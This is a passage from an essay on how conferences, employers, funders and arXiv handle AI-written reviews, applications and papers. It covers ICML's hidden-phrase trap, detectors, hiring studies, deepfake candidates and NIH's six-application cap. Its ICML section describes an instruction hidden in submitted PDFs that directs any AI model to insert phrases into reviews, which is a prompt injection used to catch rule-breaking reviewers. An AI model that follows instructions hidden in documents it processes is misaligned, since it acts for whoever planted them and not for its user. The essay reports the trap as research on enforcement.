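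ICML, another large conference, avoided detectors in 2026. It banned AI entirely for some reviewers and let others use it to understand papers and polish reviews. Nobody who strongly preferred the looser rule had to work under the stricter one. The organisers then hid an instruction in every submitted PDF for any AI model to include two phrases in its review, drawn at random for each paper from a list of 170,000.

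Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed to the ban contained the phrases. A person read each review to check that the reviewer wasn't just pointing out the trick. The conference deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers (about 2% of all submissions) submitted by 398 of the reviewers. The conference estimated the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at one in 10,000. A detector with a 0.1% error rate would be expected to flag 75 honest reviews at a conference the size of NeurIPS.

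The trap caught only people who uploaded the PDF and pasted the answer into their review, and it was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, so 795 is a minimum. The penalty was harsh on co-authors, who lost a paper because of a review they may never have seen, though ICML's *LLM Policy* had warned reviewers that this could happen. The rule banned any use of AI and the phrases showed that reviewers had used it, so the organisers did not need to judge how much of the thinking was the reviewer's.

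Policies that allow polishing require that judgement, and some researchers are trying to automate it by looking at what a review argues. *Sem-Detect* (2026) relies on the finding that AI reviews of the same paper share more points with one another than human reviews do, even after AI has polished the human ones. It misjudged fewer than 3.5% of polished reviews, about the same rate as Pangram. Saha and colleagues tried a simpler comparison and found that many polished reviews looked just like AI ones. *PeerReveal* (Li, Duarte and Li, 2026) presents a newer detector of the same type, tested on 5,430 reviews from several fields. It scored 82.4 out of 100 on a measure that averages across categories and penalises both misses and false alarms. That score is high enough to be useful for estimating how common AI reviews are, but much too low to justify punishing a reviewer.

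NeurIPS used Pangram on papers rather than reviews. In 2026 it rejected 178 submissions to its position paper track, 18.4% of the total, because Pangram had flagged a large part of their text. Saha and colleagues think this can be defensible. A paper contains many passages, and if the errors were independent, a merely polished paper would hardly ever have more than half of its passages flagged. The organisers also considered authors' declarations and submission patterns. But if an author's style triggers the detector in one passage, it may do so in all of them, and nobody has measured how often that happens.

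### A cheap screen or proof of misconduct

Detectors work well for deciding what to check. Suppose the court that receives 4,000 briefs a year bought a detector instead of asking for declarations, and it caught 90% of the 1,600 AI-drafted briefs while flagging 1% of the others. Clerks would look up the citations in the 1,464 flagged briefs. If briefs with invented cases are as easy to detect as other AI-drafted ones, eight of the 2,536 unchecked briefs would contain an invented case. That is 0.3%, well below the 1.5% at which checking was worth its cost. The court would save about $127,000 compared with checking everything, and it would not have to tell honest lawyers that their briefs had been flagged.

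This works because most people who file invented cases are careless and paste in AI text without disguising it. It would work badly against a paper mill, which can afford software that disguises AI text. It also stops saving money once AI drafts nearly everything. The institution must also be allowed to send the work to an outside company, which privacy law may prevent for students' essays.

More accurate detectors would only partly solve the problems with treating a flag as proof. People who set out to deceive can avoid detection by paying for a humanizer, while those who asked a chatbot to tidy their own paragraphs remain exposed because it didn't occur to them to use one. The accused can't examine how the detector reached its result, and a second detector trained on similar text doesn't provide independent confirmation. Turnitin itself says that its report should not be the sole basis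 for action against a student.

Still, a strong result justifies asking questions. If Pangram labels a long text fully AI-generated and the author denies using any AI, the error rates measured so far make the author's account less likely than it was before the test, often much less. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the author's own explanation of the work. Investigators should ask for these while memories are fresh and let the author see everything the panel has. They should also allow for people who write in one sitting and keep no drafts, because until recently honest writers had no reason to collect evidence of authorship.

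## Hiring when a good application no longer shows ability

Employers would learn much less from cover letters than they did a few years ago even if they knew exactly who or what wrote each one and that every statement in it was true. Courts and journals distrust AI-assisted work mainly because it may contain something false. Employers have that problem too, with invented work histories and impostors in video interviews, but a good application also used to reveal something about the person who sent it, and often it no longer does.

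### Why a tailored letter used to mean something

The standard explanation comes from the economist Michael Spence, who in 1973 used education as the example. An employer can't see how able an applicant is. But if something takes effort and is easier for able people, they may find it worth doing when others don't, and the employer can tell the two groups apart by who did it. It need not be useful to the employer.

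Suppose an able freelancer's work on a small job is worth $300 to an employer and a less able freelancer's is worth $200, and employers pay what they expect the work to be worth. A letter that engages with the details of the job takes the able freelancer $40 worth of time, because they quickly see what the job involves. It takes the less able one $120 worth. An employer who believes that an applicant is able pays $100 more, so the able freelancer gains $60 by writing the letter and the less able one would lose $20. Only the able write. In general, a letter separates the two groups when

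cost to the able < gain from seeming able < cost to the less able.

Now suppose a chatbot writes the letter for either of them at a cost of $2. The $100 gain exceeds that cost for both, so everyone sends a tailored letter and employers learn nothing from it, even though nobody has lied. If half the applicants are able, employers expect work worth $250 and pay everyone that. After the cost of the letter, every freelancer ends up with $248, which is up from $200 for the less able and down from $260 for the able. An able freelancer who still writes by hand gains nothing by it, because the employer can't see the difference, and one who sends no letter looks less able than the rest.

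Able applicants don't always lose. If three-quarters of applicants are able, employers pay everyone $275, and able freelancers keep $273, more than the $260 they kept when they had to prove themselves. Proving ability takes time, and when most applicants are able, it can take more time than it is worth.

In this example, the letter stopped showing ability because AI made it cost both groups the same. If AI only narrows the difference in cost, employers can still tell people apart, but able applicants may have to spend more than before. Suppose each page of a tailored application costs an able freelancer $10 with AI and a less able one, who needs longer to check the output, $12. One page no longer shows ability. Nine pages would, because they would cost the less able freelancer $108 to gain $100. They would cost the able one $90, more than double the $40 spent before, although each page is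 cheaper. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, derives a general version of this result in which AI companies choose their tools and prices. The paper also finds cases in which everyone sends the same application because standing out would cost able people more than recognition is worth.

### Two studies of one marketplace

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for these effects on Freelancer.com, a large online marketplace where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a short written proposal and a price. They analysed about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024 and the 2.7 million applications those jobs received.

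A language model scored how well each proposal fitted its job by answering nine questions, each worth 0, 1 or 2. Five questions were about tailoring, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the post and understood how hard the task was. The other four covered relevant skills, experience, English and tone. The tailoring questions counted double, and a proposal scored zero on them if it was almost identical to another by the same person. The final score ran from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

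Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a proposal one standard deviation better than another raised a freelancer's chance of getting the job as much as bidding $26 less, when bids averaged about $149. Employers seem to have valued how well a proposal was tailored to the job rather than its general polish, which had no detectable effect when Galdin and Silbert scored it separately.

The advantage made sense because tailoring took effort. The platform records when a freelancer opens a job post and when they apply, so Galdin and Silbert could measure how long each proposal took. The average was under a minute and a half. Freelancers who took longer wrote proposals that fit the job better, and the same freelancer also wrote better-fitting proposals when they spent more time. Hired freelancers who had spent longer on their proposals were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star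 rating.

In April 2023 Freelancer.com gave some paying members a button that writes a proposal from the job description. Proposals written with it averaged 11.9 on the 18-point scale in 2024, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among these proposals, those that freelancers spent longer on scored lower. From late March 2024, employers valued a proposal one standard deviation better only as much as a $15 lower bid. Better proposals no longer predicted a five-star result, so employers apparently kept paying a little for tailoring after it had stopped being informative.

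The proposals' scores varied more than before, so employers could still see which ones fitted the job better, but a better fit was no longer a sign of a better worker.

These figures can't show who would get the jobs if proposals carried no information at all. To estimate this, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT, fitted the model to the data, and simulated the same market without the information in proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Nobody has observed these changes, which the model predicts if AI makes writing effortless and alters nothing else.

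The result depends on two estimates. First, abler freelancers tend to need more money to take a job, so employers who can't see ability and choose more by price hire less able people. Second, the information employers would still have, such as country and reputation on the platform, explains only about 3% of the differences in ability. The most able freelancers with the highest costs lose most, as their hiring falls by 24%. Average wages fall by 5%, and freelancers as a group are 4% worse off. Employers are very slightly better off, because lower wages make up for weaker work.

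There is reason to treat the 19% with some care, because Galdin and Silbert had no test of ability and inferred it from people's bids and the time they spent on proposals. The "ablest fifth" are therefore roughly the people the old system of proposals favoured, and it is not surprising that they lose when that system goes. The simulated employers also can't look for new evidence, while real ones can ask for a sample of work.

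Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that employers on the same platform did turn to other signals. They studied 5.8 million bids for web programming and internet marketing jobs over eight months of 2023, and measured tailoring more simply, by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post. After the platform introduced its writing tool, the link between tailoring and a callback (a private message from the employer) weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and a job offer disappeared. The link between callbacks and a freelancer's reputation score grew by 22%.

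The fall was largest, at 70%, for letters written with the tool, but it was still 36% for letters written without it. Some of those may have been written with ChatGPT, which the researchers could not observe. But many freelancers must have kept writing their own letters, and employers discounted those too because they could not see who had used the tool. Employers who had hired on the platform before cut the weight they gave to tailoring by about half, while other employers cut it by just over a quarter.

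Freelancers who had previously written generic letters improved more with the tool than those who had written well-tailored ones. Over three-quarters of the letters went out within a minute of the freelancer clicking the button. Freelancers who spent longer editing a draft were more likely to get the job, though they may also have spent longer on jobs that suited them.

Cui and colleagues found no change in the number of jobs filled, the number completed, or what they paid. This is compatible with Galdin and Silbert's simulation, which predicted only small changes in hiring and pay even if the signal disappeared completely, and it had not completely disappeared in 2023. The simulation's main prediction was about which freelancers get the work, which totals don't show.

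The shift towards reputation is hardest on people who don't have one. Before ChatGPT, 71% of the freelancers in Galdin and Silbert's data had never won a job on the platform. A careful letter was one of the few ways they could stand out against somebody with fifty good reviews. The loss of the letter may matter more outside such marketplaces, where employers hiring people for their first job have no star ratings to use instead. Both studies cover one platform with short, low-paid jobs, so they can't show whether it does.

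### What recruiters can and can't tell

Two experiments at Tilburg University in the Netherlands come closer to ordinary graduate hiring. For *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues asked 137 students to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. Half could use ChatGPT. Two recruiters from each company then graded the letters without knowing there were two groups.

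Cover letters that students wrote with ChatGPT scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher than those written without it, and the weakest letters gained the most. The ChatGPT letters had 39% fewer language errors per word, but also longer words and harder sentences. Yet the students who used it were no more likely to get an interview. ChatGPT improved the openings and closings, but recruiters' decisions depended mostly on clarity and the motivation section, where it made no significant difference. With 137 students, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on interviews. It also used the free version of ChatGPT from spring 2024. Niccolò Zaccaria, one of the researchers, says in SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* that newer tools will probably have larger effects.

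In the other experiment, 401 recruiters graded a selection of these letters. One group knew that ChatGPT had helped with some of the letters but not which ones. When asked to identify them, they were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Another group knew which letters ChatGPT had helped with. They graded those letters much as other recruiters did, but gave higher marks to strong letters written without help and were more likely to invite the applicants who wrote them.

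Strong writers would therefore benefit if employers knew they had worked alone. But a chatbot user can write "I wrote this letter myself" as easily as anyone else, so the statement fails Spence's test. In a survey of 874 HR professionals described in NextShark's *Job recruiters face growing flood of AI-generated resumes and deepfakes*, nearly half said they had rejected résumés they suspected AI had written. If they judge résumés only as accurately as the Tilburg recruiters judged letters, they reject people who wrote their own about as often as people who didn't. The best detection software is much more accurate, though it still does poorly on text that AI has only polished.

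Using AI for the first sift creates a different problem, because a high score may partly reflect which chatbot the applicant uses. Abbas Nejad and colleagues also had ChatGPT grade their letters, and it consistently gave higher marks to the ones it had helped write. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports a similar finding. Models wrote those letters from a CV and a job description, and every letter was signed "Alexis" to hide the applicant's gender.

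### Why AI can make applications more or less informative

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows that applications can become easier to write without becoming less informative, depending on which applicants AI helps most.

Suppose an expert's unaided pitch would score about 60 out of 100 and a novice's about 50, with some random variation. If ChatGPT adds 5 points to the expert's pitch and 15 to the novice's, both score 65 and the reader can't tell them apart. If it adds 15 to the expert's and 5 to the novice's, the scores are 75 and 55, and the reader can tell them apart more easily than without ChatGPT. A very large advantage for novices could also help. If their pitches rose to 90 while experts' rose only to 65, a reader who knew about the effect could infer that the lower-scoring pitch came from the expert. Cowgill and colleagues think this last case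 is unlikely in practice.

In their formal model, this is the covariance between a person's expertise and the boost they get from AI. Accuracy improves if the covariance is strongly positive or strongly negative, and falls in the wide range between. It falls even at zero, where experts and novices gain equally on average, because the boost still varies from person to person. The reader can't tell whether a good pitch reflects its author's expertise or an unusually large boost.

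They tested the model in 2023 with 343 people writing pitches and 801 judging them. The writers had experience in one of two fields, for example data science but not management consulting, and pitched themselves for jobs in both. Others pitched business ideas in the same way. Everyone wrote each pitch unaided, then revised it with ChatGPT. The judges, who had experience of hiring or investing in the field, were told which pitches had been revised with ChatGPT and estimated how likely each writer was to be experienced.

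With ChatGPT, the pitches were better on average and more alike. Screening errors rose by 4% to 9%, depending on the measure. The judges' average estimate of the share of experts stayed at 45%, but they found it harder to tell who the experts were. They also offered 6% to 9% more, a little over $2 per pitch, for better evidence such as a background check.

The loss in accuracy is small partly because the judges were inaccurate even without ChatGPT. Half the writers were experts in the field they pitched for, so a judge who answered "50%" every time would have had an average squared error of 0.25. The judges averaged 0.30 without ChatGPT and 0.31 with it. The 9% figure comes from comparing logarithms of the errors, and the difference between 0.30 and 0.31 could be chance. Freelancer.com's employers had learned something useful from tailored letters, while these judges learned very little from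 the pitches and were overconfident. The judges also knew which pitches had been written with ChatGPT's help, which employers normally don't know.

For writers from countries where English is not a main language, the covariance was positive, meaning ChatGPT helped experts more than novices. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that experts know their field's technical terms even when their general English is weak, so they can direct the chatbot and judge what it produces. On the measure that showed the 9% rise overall, judges' errors about these writers fell by roughly 16%, while errors about writers from English-speaking countries rose by about 19%. The improvement is plausible but uncertain, because ChatGPT made almost no difference for writers from non-English-speaking countries on the other measure, which captures how uncertain the judges were.

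If the effect is real, an employer who marks down every letter that reads like a chatbot's will lose information about the applicants whose ability was hardest to see before. Galdin and Silbert make the related point that in a crowded market everybody uses AI to look as good as possible. Where jobs are easier to find, people may use it to explain what kind of work they want, and then better writing helps both applicants and employers.

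### Invented histories and impostors

Some applicants invent employers, references or diplomas, or send somebody more skilled to the interview. Some use software to change their face or voice on a video call. According to Fortune (2025), some impostors want several salaries at once, while others are North Korean engineers posing as Americans. One startup founder told the magazine that about 95% of the résumés he received came from these North Korean engineers.

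That founder's experience is extreme, and nobody has measured how common fake candidates are across the labour market. The most useful figure comes from an executive who investigated the 827 applications for one software job at his company and found that about 100 of them, or 12%, were attached to fake identities (Fortune, 2025). But he investigated because he suspected a problem, and remote software jobs probably attract more impostors than most. One person or gang can also send hundreds of applications, so the share of fake applications can be much higher than the share of fake applicants.

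Most of the other evidence comes from surveys that ask managers whether they have ever met a fake candidate:

| Who answered | What they reported | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring managers | 17% had met candidates using deepfake technology in video interviews | Fortune |
| HR professionals | 17% had detected voice cloning or filters in interviews, and 15% face-swapping | NextShark |

FM magazine's *AI hiring saves time, but fraud risks are growing* cites a survey of more than 500 recruiters and hiring managers in Ireland, Germany and the UK, in which 25% reported a mismatch between the applicant and the person in the interview. In a survey described by TechRadar, 31% of managers had interviewed someone later found to be using a false identity.

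These percentages are compatible with very few fakes. If one candidate in a thousand is an impostor, a manager who has interviewed 200 people has an 18% chance of having met at least one. The headline figure in *41% of Organizations Have Hired a Fake Candidate* (Sutherland, 2026), from a GetReal Security survey of IT, security and fraud managers, could also result from very few fakes. If one new employee in 2,000 is fake, a company that hires 1,000 people has a 39% chance of hiring at least one. Security companies that run such surveys also have a commercial interest in the results, and many managers report suspicions they never confirmed.

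Checking finalists' identity can be worthwhile even if few of them are impostors, because an impostor with access to a company's systems can do a lot of damage. Suppose a check costs $10 and catches 90% of impostors, who would each do $50,000 of damage. It also wrongly fails 1% of honest finalists, who each lose a job worth $10,000 to them. By the formula used earlier for briefs, the check is worthwhile if more than about one finalist in 400 is an impostor. The threshold is that high mostly because of the harm to honest finalists. If a member of staff calls everyone who fails and clears nine-tenths of the honest ones, the threshold falls to about one in 2,200.

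Interviewers also have to decide what to do when something seems wrong during a call. One interviewer, Moczadło, told Fortune that his company used to give people "the benefit of the doubt" if their camera seemed broken. Moczadło ended one interview after the candidate twice ignored a request, and the company now stops any interview in which the candidate's real camera is off. The rule is easy to apply and probably effective, but an honest applicant with a broken camera loses the interview unless the company offers another date.

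Rebholz, a security specialist, made the opposite choice. In CX Today's *Deepfakes Are Entering the Talent Pool, Putting Customer Trust at Risk*, he recalls being 95% sure that the candidate was a deepfake and still worrying that he might deny a real person a job. He finished the interview and then sent clips to a detection company, which confirmed his suspicion. Finishing the call carried very little risk, because nobody gets access to anything during an interview and the check only had to happen before an offer.

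Applicants have begun to doubt recruiters as well. *The Candidate Might Not Be Who You Think* (Backaitis, 2026) describes a jobseeker who answered a recruiter's call by asking whether the caller was a real person.

### What employers check instead

Identity checks deal with impostors, but they don't show whether a real applicant can do the job. To judge that, employers need evidence that AI can't easily produce, and every kind they have turned to puts some people at a disadvantage.

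| Evidence | What it can show | Who pays | Whom it disadvantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and work history | Past performance | Almost free once the record exists | Newcomers |
| Referral | That an insider will risk some reputation for the applicant | Mostly the person who refers | People without contacts |
| Supervised test | What the applicant can do alone, now | Every applicant, in time; the employer, for supervision | People with little spare time, or who need equipment the test does not allow |
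| In-person interview | Unaided answers, and that the applicant is a real person | Staff time and travel | People who live far away, care for others or cannot travel |
| Identity check | That the applicant is who they claim to be | A small fee for the employer | People whose documents don't match, or whom the software misreads |
| Short paid trial | Performance in the job itself | Wages and supervision | People who would have to leave a secure job |

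The difficulty is mostly the number of applicants. Judd Kessler, an economist at the Wharton business school, writes in Knowledge at Wharton that firms sometimes sort through 250 or more candidates for one position. Reading 250 letters at two minutes each takes about eight hours, whereas interviewing everyone for an hour would take more than six weeks of one person's working time. The stronger checks therefore come late, and the employer still needs a quick way to decide who reaches them. When letters stop helping, the quick signals left are often reputation, a well-known former employer and a word from an insider.

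Kessler treats hiring as a "hidden market", where price alone doesn't decide who gets what. In Fortune (2026), he gives examples of how people get ahead in such markets, including knowing a roadie who can get you backstage and having a graduate of a university vouch for you. A referral works as a signal for the reason Spence gave, which is that an employee has more to lose by recommending a bad colleague than a good one. But whether applicants know someone who can refer them depends on family, education and previous jobs at least as much as on ability.

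In-person interviews seem to be returning. The Interview Guys' *The Deepfake Candidate Problem Is Changing Remote Hiring for Everyone*, a careers blog post, reports that 72% of recruiting leaders now hold them to combat fraud, and that Google, McKinsey and Cisco have brought back mandatory in-person rounds. The post is a weak source for the exact figure, but the trend is believable. Cowgill and colleagues also found that recruiters most often chose interviews when asked what they would use instead of written pitches. An employer that interviews only three finalists in person can pay their fares for far less than one bad hire would cost. Otherwise the applicants pay, including the two who don't get the job.

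Supervised tests are the best option for newcomers because they let people without a record or contacts show what they can do. But supervision over a video link now offers little assurance. According to SHRM, a professional body for human resources staff, invisible overlays can show candidates AI-generated answers that the interviewer can't see, even when the candidate shares the screen. One warning sign is a candidate who does very well but can't answer follow-up questions about their answers. Interviewers can check for this by asking every candidate to explain or change part of their solution, which is fairer than watching for people who glance away from the camera.

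Tests also shift some of the work of hiring to applicants. By 2024 the average coding job on Freelancer.com attracted about 63 applications and paid the winner about $108. If every applicant took an hour-long test, they would together spend 63 hours competing for a $108 job. It makes sense for employers there to rely on reputation instead, even if that hurts newcomers. For a permanent job, an hour-long test is more reasonable if the employer gives it only to people it would seriously consider. The employer could also reserve some places on the test for randomly chosen applicants without a track record, which would show how many good people its initial screening misses.

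More supervised testing may not always give employers more information. In Vaccari's model, applicants prove their ability partly through AI-assisted writing and partly through harder evidence such as a supervised work trial. When trials get longer, able applicants rely on them more and need AI less. If only one company sells the AI tool, it may then find it more profitable to design and price the tool for less able applicants who want to blend in, and employers can end up knowing less. If two or more companies sell the same tool, however, competition pushes its price down to cost and employers can see applicants' ability. Since several companies now sell similar chatbots, employers probably needn't worry much about this effect.

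Automated checks carry a legal risk too. An article on the American news site Cumberlink warns that unaudited tools for catching deepfake candidates can expose employers to discrimination claims. The US agency that enforces employment discrimination law has made AI in hiring a priority through 2027. A tool that more often misjudges people with certain accents, faces or disabilities would reject honest applicants, and the employer might never notice because those applicants would not be there to complain.

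Galdin and Silbert suggest that employers could rely less on evidence gathered before hiring and offer more short contracts, so that they learn how good people are from their work. This would suit jobs that divide into small pieces and people who are out of work. Somebody with a permanent job and a mortgage would be taking a much bigger risk, and the employer might have to pay them extra for the trial.

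## Limits on how much one person may submit

An employer who gets too many applications can look for evidence that AI can't easily produce. Research funders and preprint servers have tried the simpler approach of limiting how many submissions each person may send.

An institution can enforce a cap on submissions without deciding whether a submission is sound, who wrote it or whether its author is honest. Someone with forty good proposals has to drop most of them, as does someone with forty invented ones, and neither has to answer an accusation. The cap saves reviewers time, and the institution can go on presuming honesty because it has fewer submissions to check.

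A cap also gives applicants a reason to be selective again, now that AI has made applications quick to write. Suppose AI lets a scientist write a grant application in two hours, and three reviewers then spend four hours each on it. Forty applications take the scientist 80 hours and the reviewers 480. Since the scientist doesn't have to spend the reviewers' hours, it makes sense to send every idea. If the limit is six, the scientist has a reason to pick the best ideas. That choice gives reviewers evidence of which ideas the scientist thinks are strongest, which polished prose no longer does.

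A cap also keeps out honest work. The institution in the earlier example had staff for 2,000 checks a year, received 4,000 submissions, 5% of them fabricated, and accepted 110 fabrications. A cap that halved the submissions would reduce the accepted fabrications to 10 and prevent $500,000 of losses. It would also hold back 1,900 honest submissions, so it is worthwhile only if holding one back does less than about $263 of harm. If the institution could hire enough staff to check everything, the cap would be the better choice only if that harm were below about $99. An author who has to wait a month to post a paper may lose less than that, but a scientist who has to wait a year to apply for a grant probably loses far more. These figures hold only if the submissions above the cap are fabricated at the same rate as the rest. If more of them are fabricated, the cap is more worthwhile.

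### When a cap reduces the total

A cap removes only the submissions that exceed a person's limit, so its effect on the total depends on how many submissions come from people who would have gone over it. The invented figures in this table show what a limit of two a month per person would do to 40,000 submissions.

| Who sends the 40,000 | Total under the cap | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 people send one, 5,000 send two and 1,000 send ten | 32,000 | 20% |
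| 30,000 people send one, 4,700 send two and 200 send three | 39,800 | 0.5% |
| The same as the first row, but each of the 1,000 has four co-authors who submit eight of the ten papers | 40,000 | None |

A cap on submissions per person works when a few people submit a great deal and can't get others to submit for them, but it does almost nothing when AI makes everyone a little more productive. If 20,000 people each went from one paper a month to two, the total would double, and a limit of two a month would not block any papers.

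### Six grant applications a year

In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American medical research, announced a cap of six applications a year for each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project (notice NOT-OD-25-132). NIH (2025) explained in the Federal Register that AI tools had enabled some investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in one round. The cap covers new applications, renewals, revisions and second attempts at a rejected proposal, and it applies to applications due from 25 September 2025.

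University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132* (2025), a memo to research administrators, explains that NIH counts an application in the year its advisory council considers it, not the year the scientist submits it. Applications reviewed in October and November 2025 went to the January 2026 council and so counted toward the 2026 limit. An application counts against every principal investigator on it, but not against people in other roles, such as co-investigators and mentors. Applications that fail the administrative check before peer review don't count. Training grants and conference grants are among the exemptions.

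A scientist who has reached NIH's limit of six applications can ask a colleague to lead a seventh, but it then counts as one of the colleague's own six. That makes the limit much harder to avoid than one that counts only the person who submits the application.

NIH does not say in the notice how many people the limit will affect. It says only that the percentage of applications from investigators who average more than six a year is "relatively low" and that the limit will affect relatively few people. The cap would reduce current volume by less than that percentage, because those investigators may still submit six applications each. If they submitted 3% of all applications, for example, the total would fall by less than 3%.

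The cap makes more sense as insurance against a few people submitting very large numbers of applications. If a funder had 10,000 investigators who each sent two applications a year, and 100 of them began sending 40 in each of three annual rounds, the total would rise from 20,000 to 31,800. With a limit of six per person per year, it would rise to 20,400. NIH had already seen that one person could submit 40 in a round, and AI was not going to make that harder.

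This precaution lowers the chance of winning a grant for honest scientists who would have exceeded the limit. If each application has a 10% chance of success, sending ten gives a 65% chance of winning at least one grant, while sending six gives a 47% chance. Other applicants gain very little if the people above the limit account for few applications. NIH could show how much the scientists above the limit lose by publishing how many investigators reached six applications in 2026, how many of them had sent more in earlier years and how often their applications had succeeded.

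### NIH's rule on original ideas

A second rule in the same notice does involve a judgement about people. NIH will not treat an application as the applicant's original idea if AI "substantially developed" it or any section of it. If NIH detects AI after making an award, it may refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity, which examines research misconduct. It may also disallow costs, withhold future awards, or suspend or end the grant. NIH says it will keep using the latest technology to identify AI-generated applications.

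NIH reasonably asks scientists to propose their own ideas, and its *Apply Responsibly* (2025) describes mass submission as a threat to fairness and originality and a strain on reviewers. But the rule uses the origin of the text to judge the origin of the idea. Detection software could flag a scientist who spent three years on a hypothesis and then had a chatbot draft the methods section, but it would miss one who got the hypothesis from a chatbot and wrote every word by hand.

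NIH also doesn't define "substantially developed" in the notice. The detectors described earlier can't show whether an application fits that description, since Pangram flagged 64% of the human-written abstracts that Karr and colleagues had a model polish. A funder that ran such software over its awards would flag many scientists who had only used a model to polish their prose, and by then they would have hired staff and started work. An investigation might clear them, but it would be slow.

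The cap already stops anyone from flooding NIH with machine-made proposals, whoever had the ideas. The originality rule also exposes people who stay within the limit to penalties, and NIH would need better evidence than a detector's score to enforce it fairly. Drafts, notes and a conversation about the project would help, as they do for students.

### What happened to proposals written with AI

Before the NIH rule took effect, the agency's reviewers seem to have slightly favoured proposals with more AI writing. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) draws on confidential proposals that two large American universities sent to funders, including rejected ones, which researchers rarely get to see. About 4,100 went to NIH and 1,600 to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields of basic science, with planned start dates from 2021 to 2025.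 The paper also uses the public summaries of some 74,000 NIH and 57,000 NSF awards.

They estimated what share of the sentences in an abstract a model had altered, using the same kind of word-frequency method as He and Bu. They calibrated it on abstracts from 2021 and on versions of those abstracts that an older model, GPT-3.5, had rewritten. From 2023 the estimates rose sharply and split into two groups, one near zero and the other around 10–15% of sentences, so some applicants were avoiding AI while others used it for a noticeable part of the text.

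They converted each abstract into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for abstracts on similar subjects. To measure distinctiveness, they calculated each abstract's average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before, then ranked the abstracts by that distance. The table compares abstracts with low (25th percentile) and high (75th percentile) AI use.

| Outcome with high rather than low AI use | NIH | NSF |
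|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness of funded projects | About 4 percentile points lower | About 5 percentile points lower |
| Chance of winning the grant | About 4 percentage points higher | No detectable difference |
| Publications in the first year or two | About 5% more | No detectable difference |

The extra publications at NIH were mostly ordinary. Qian and colleagues found no significant increase in papers among the 5% most cited in their field.

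Each comparison is between proposals by the same investigator, so the results can't be due to stronger scientists using AI more. They could be due to scientists using it more for certain projects. Someone might write an ambitious proposal alone and use a chatbot for a routine follow-up, which would be closer to past grants and perhaps easier to fund. Qian and colleagues raise this possibility and describe the results as correlations. They also had a model rewrite the 2021 abstracts, which hardly changed the abstracts' distinctiveness, so the difference in later years probably comes from the ideas and not only from the wording.

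A four-point advantage is substantial if it is real. At a 20% success rate, it raises an application's chance to 24%, as much as sending 1.2 applications instead of one. The loss of distinctiveness is small for a single proposal, moving one in the middle of the ranking to about the 46th percentile. It would matter if it happened to most of the proposals an agency receives, because the whole portfolio would move closer to what the agency already funds.

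This gives some support to NIH's concern about originality, but not much to its remedy. Using AI to alter 10–15% of the sentences hardly counts as substantially developing a proposal with it, so most of the applicants in the study who used AI would probably be within the rules. A cap doesn't address the problem either, and may make it worse, because somebody limited to six applications a year has a reason to use them for safe ideas.

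All the NIH proposals in the study predate the new policy. Applications under it first went to the council in January 2026, so none of those projects could have started in 2025. Running the same analysis on later proposals would show whether scientists responded to the threat of a misconduct referral by using less AI. The study also covers only two universities, and scientists may write abstracts differently from the rest of a proposal.

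*LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) analyses 221,425 abstracts of grants awarded by NSF, NIH and UK Research and Innovation. The abstracts can show how AI writing spread among successful applicants in the US and UK, but without the rejected proposals they can't show whether AI helped anyone win a grant.

### Other ways to ration grants

NSF's AI policy is less strict than NIH's. According to Qian and colleagues, NSF holds investigators responsible for the accuracy and originality of their proposals and encourages them to disclose AI use. This protects honest users but does not limit the number of proposals, and low disclosure rates in courts and journals suggest that reviewers will learn little from the disclosures.

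A funder with too many proposals could also draw lots among those that pass a basic check. This spares reviewers the hardest part of their job, ranking good proposals against each other, but it favors people who submit more proposals. If 1,000 proposals pass and there is money for 100, someone with one proposal among them has a 10% chance of a grant, while someone with 40 can expect four grants on average. At the same odds, a limit of six proposals per person would reduce the most anyone could expect to 0.6 grants. A lottery needs a cap more than ordinary review does, because in ordinary review forty weak proposals may all fail.

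Limits on resubmitting rejected proposals could once save reviewers a good deal of repeated work, because turning an old proposal into a new one took weeks. A chatbot can now change the title, framing and order of the aims in a few minutes, and a reviewer has to read the result to recognize the project. Such limits would then mainly stop people who openly resubmit work they have improved in response to criticism. NIH's cap counts a resubmission like any other application, so applicants gain nothing by disguising one.

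AI screening is the only one of these options that can expand as easily as the number of submissions. It could reliably catch incomplete forms, invented references and near-copies of earlier proposals. Letting it judge merit is riskier. ChatGPT gave higher marks to cover letters it had helped to write, and a funder whose screening software had the same bias would give applicants a reason to use more AI. The funder could test for this cheaply by having a model rewrite a few hundred old proposals and checking whether their scores rose.

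### Two papers a month

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers per calendar month, in addition to its existing limit of three submissions in progress at a time. Monthly submissions had taken eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then doubled again in two years.

Boboris explains on arXiv's blog that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce papers, and moderators restricted the few people who submitted far more. Nobody knows any longer what a plausible rate is, and arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it works that out and improves its tools. Gault (2026), a journalist at 404 Media, reports that before the cap, each moderator decided whom to restrict. A uniform limit takes that decision away from moderators, so a scientist who reaches it has no reason to feel accused, as they might have when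 a moderator singled them out.

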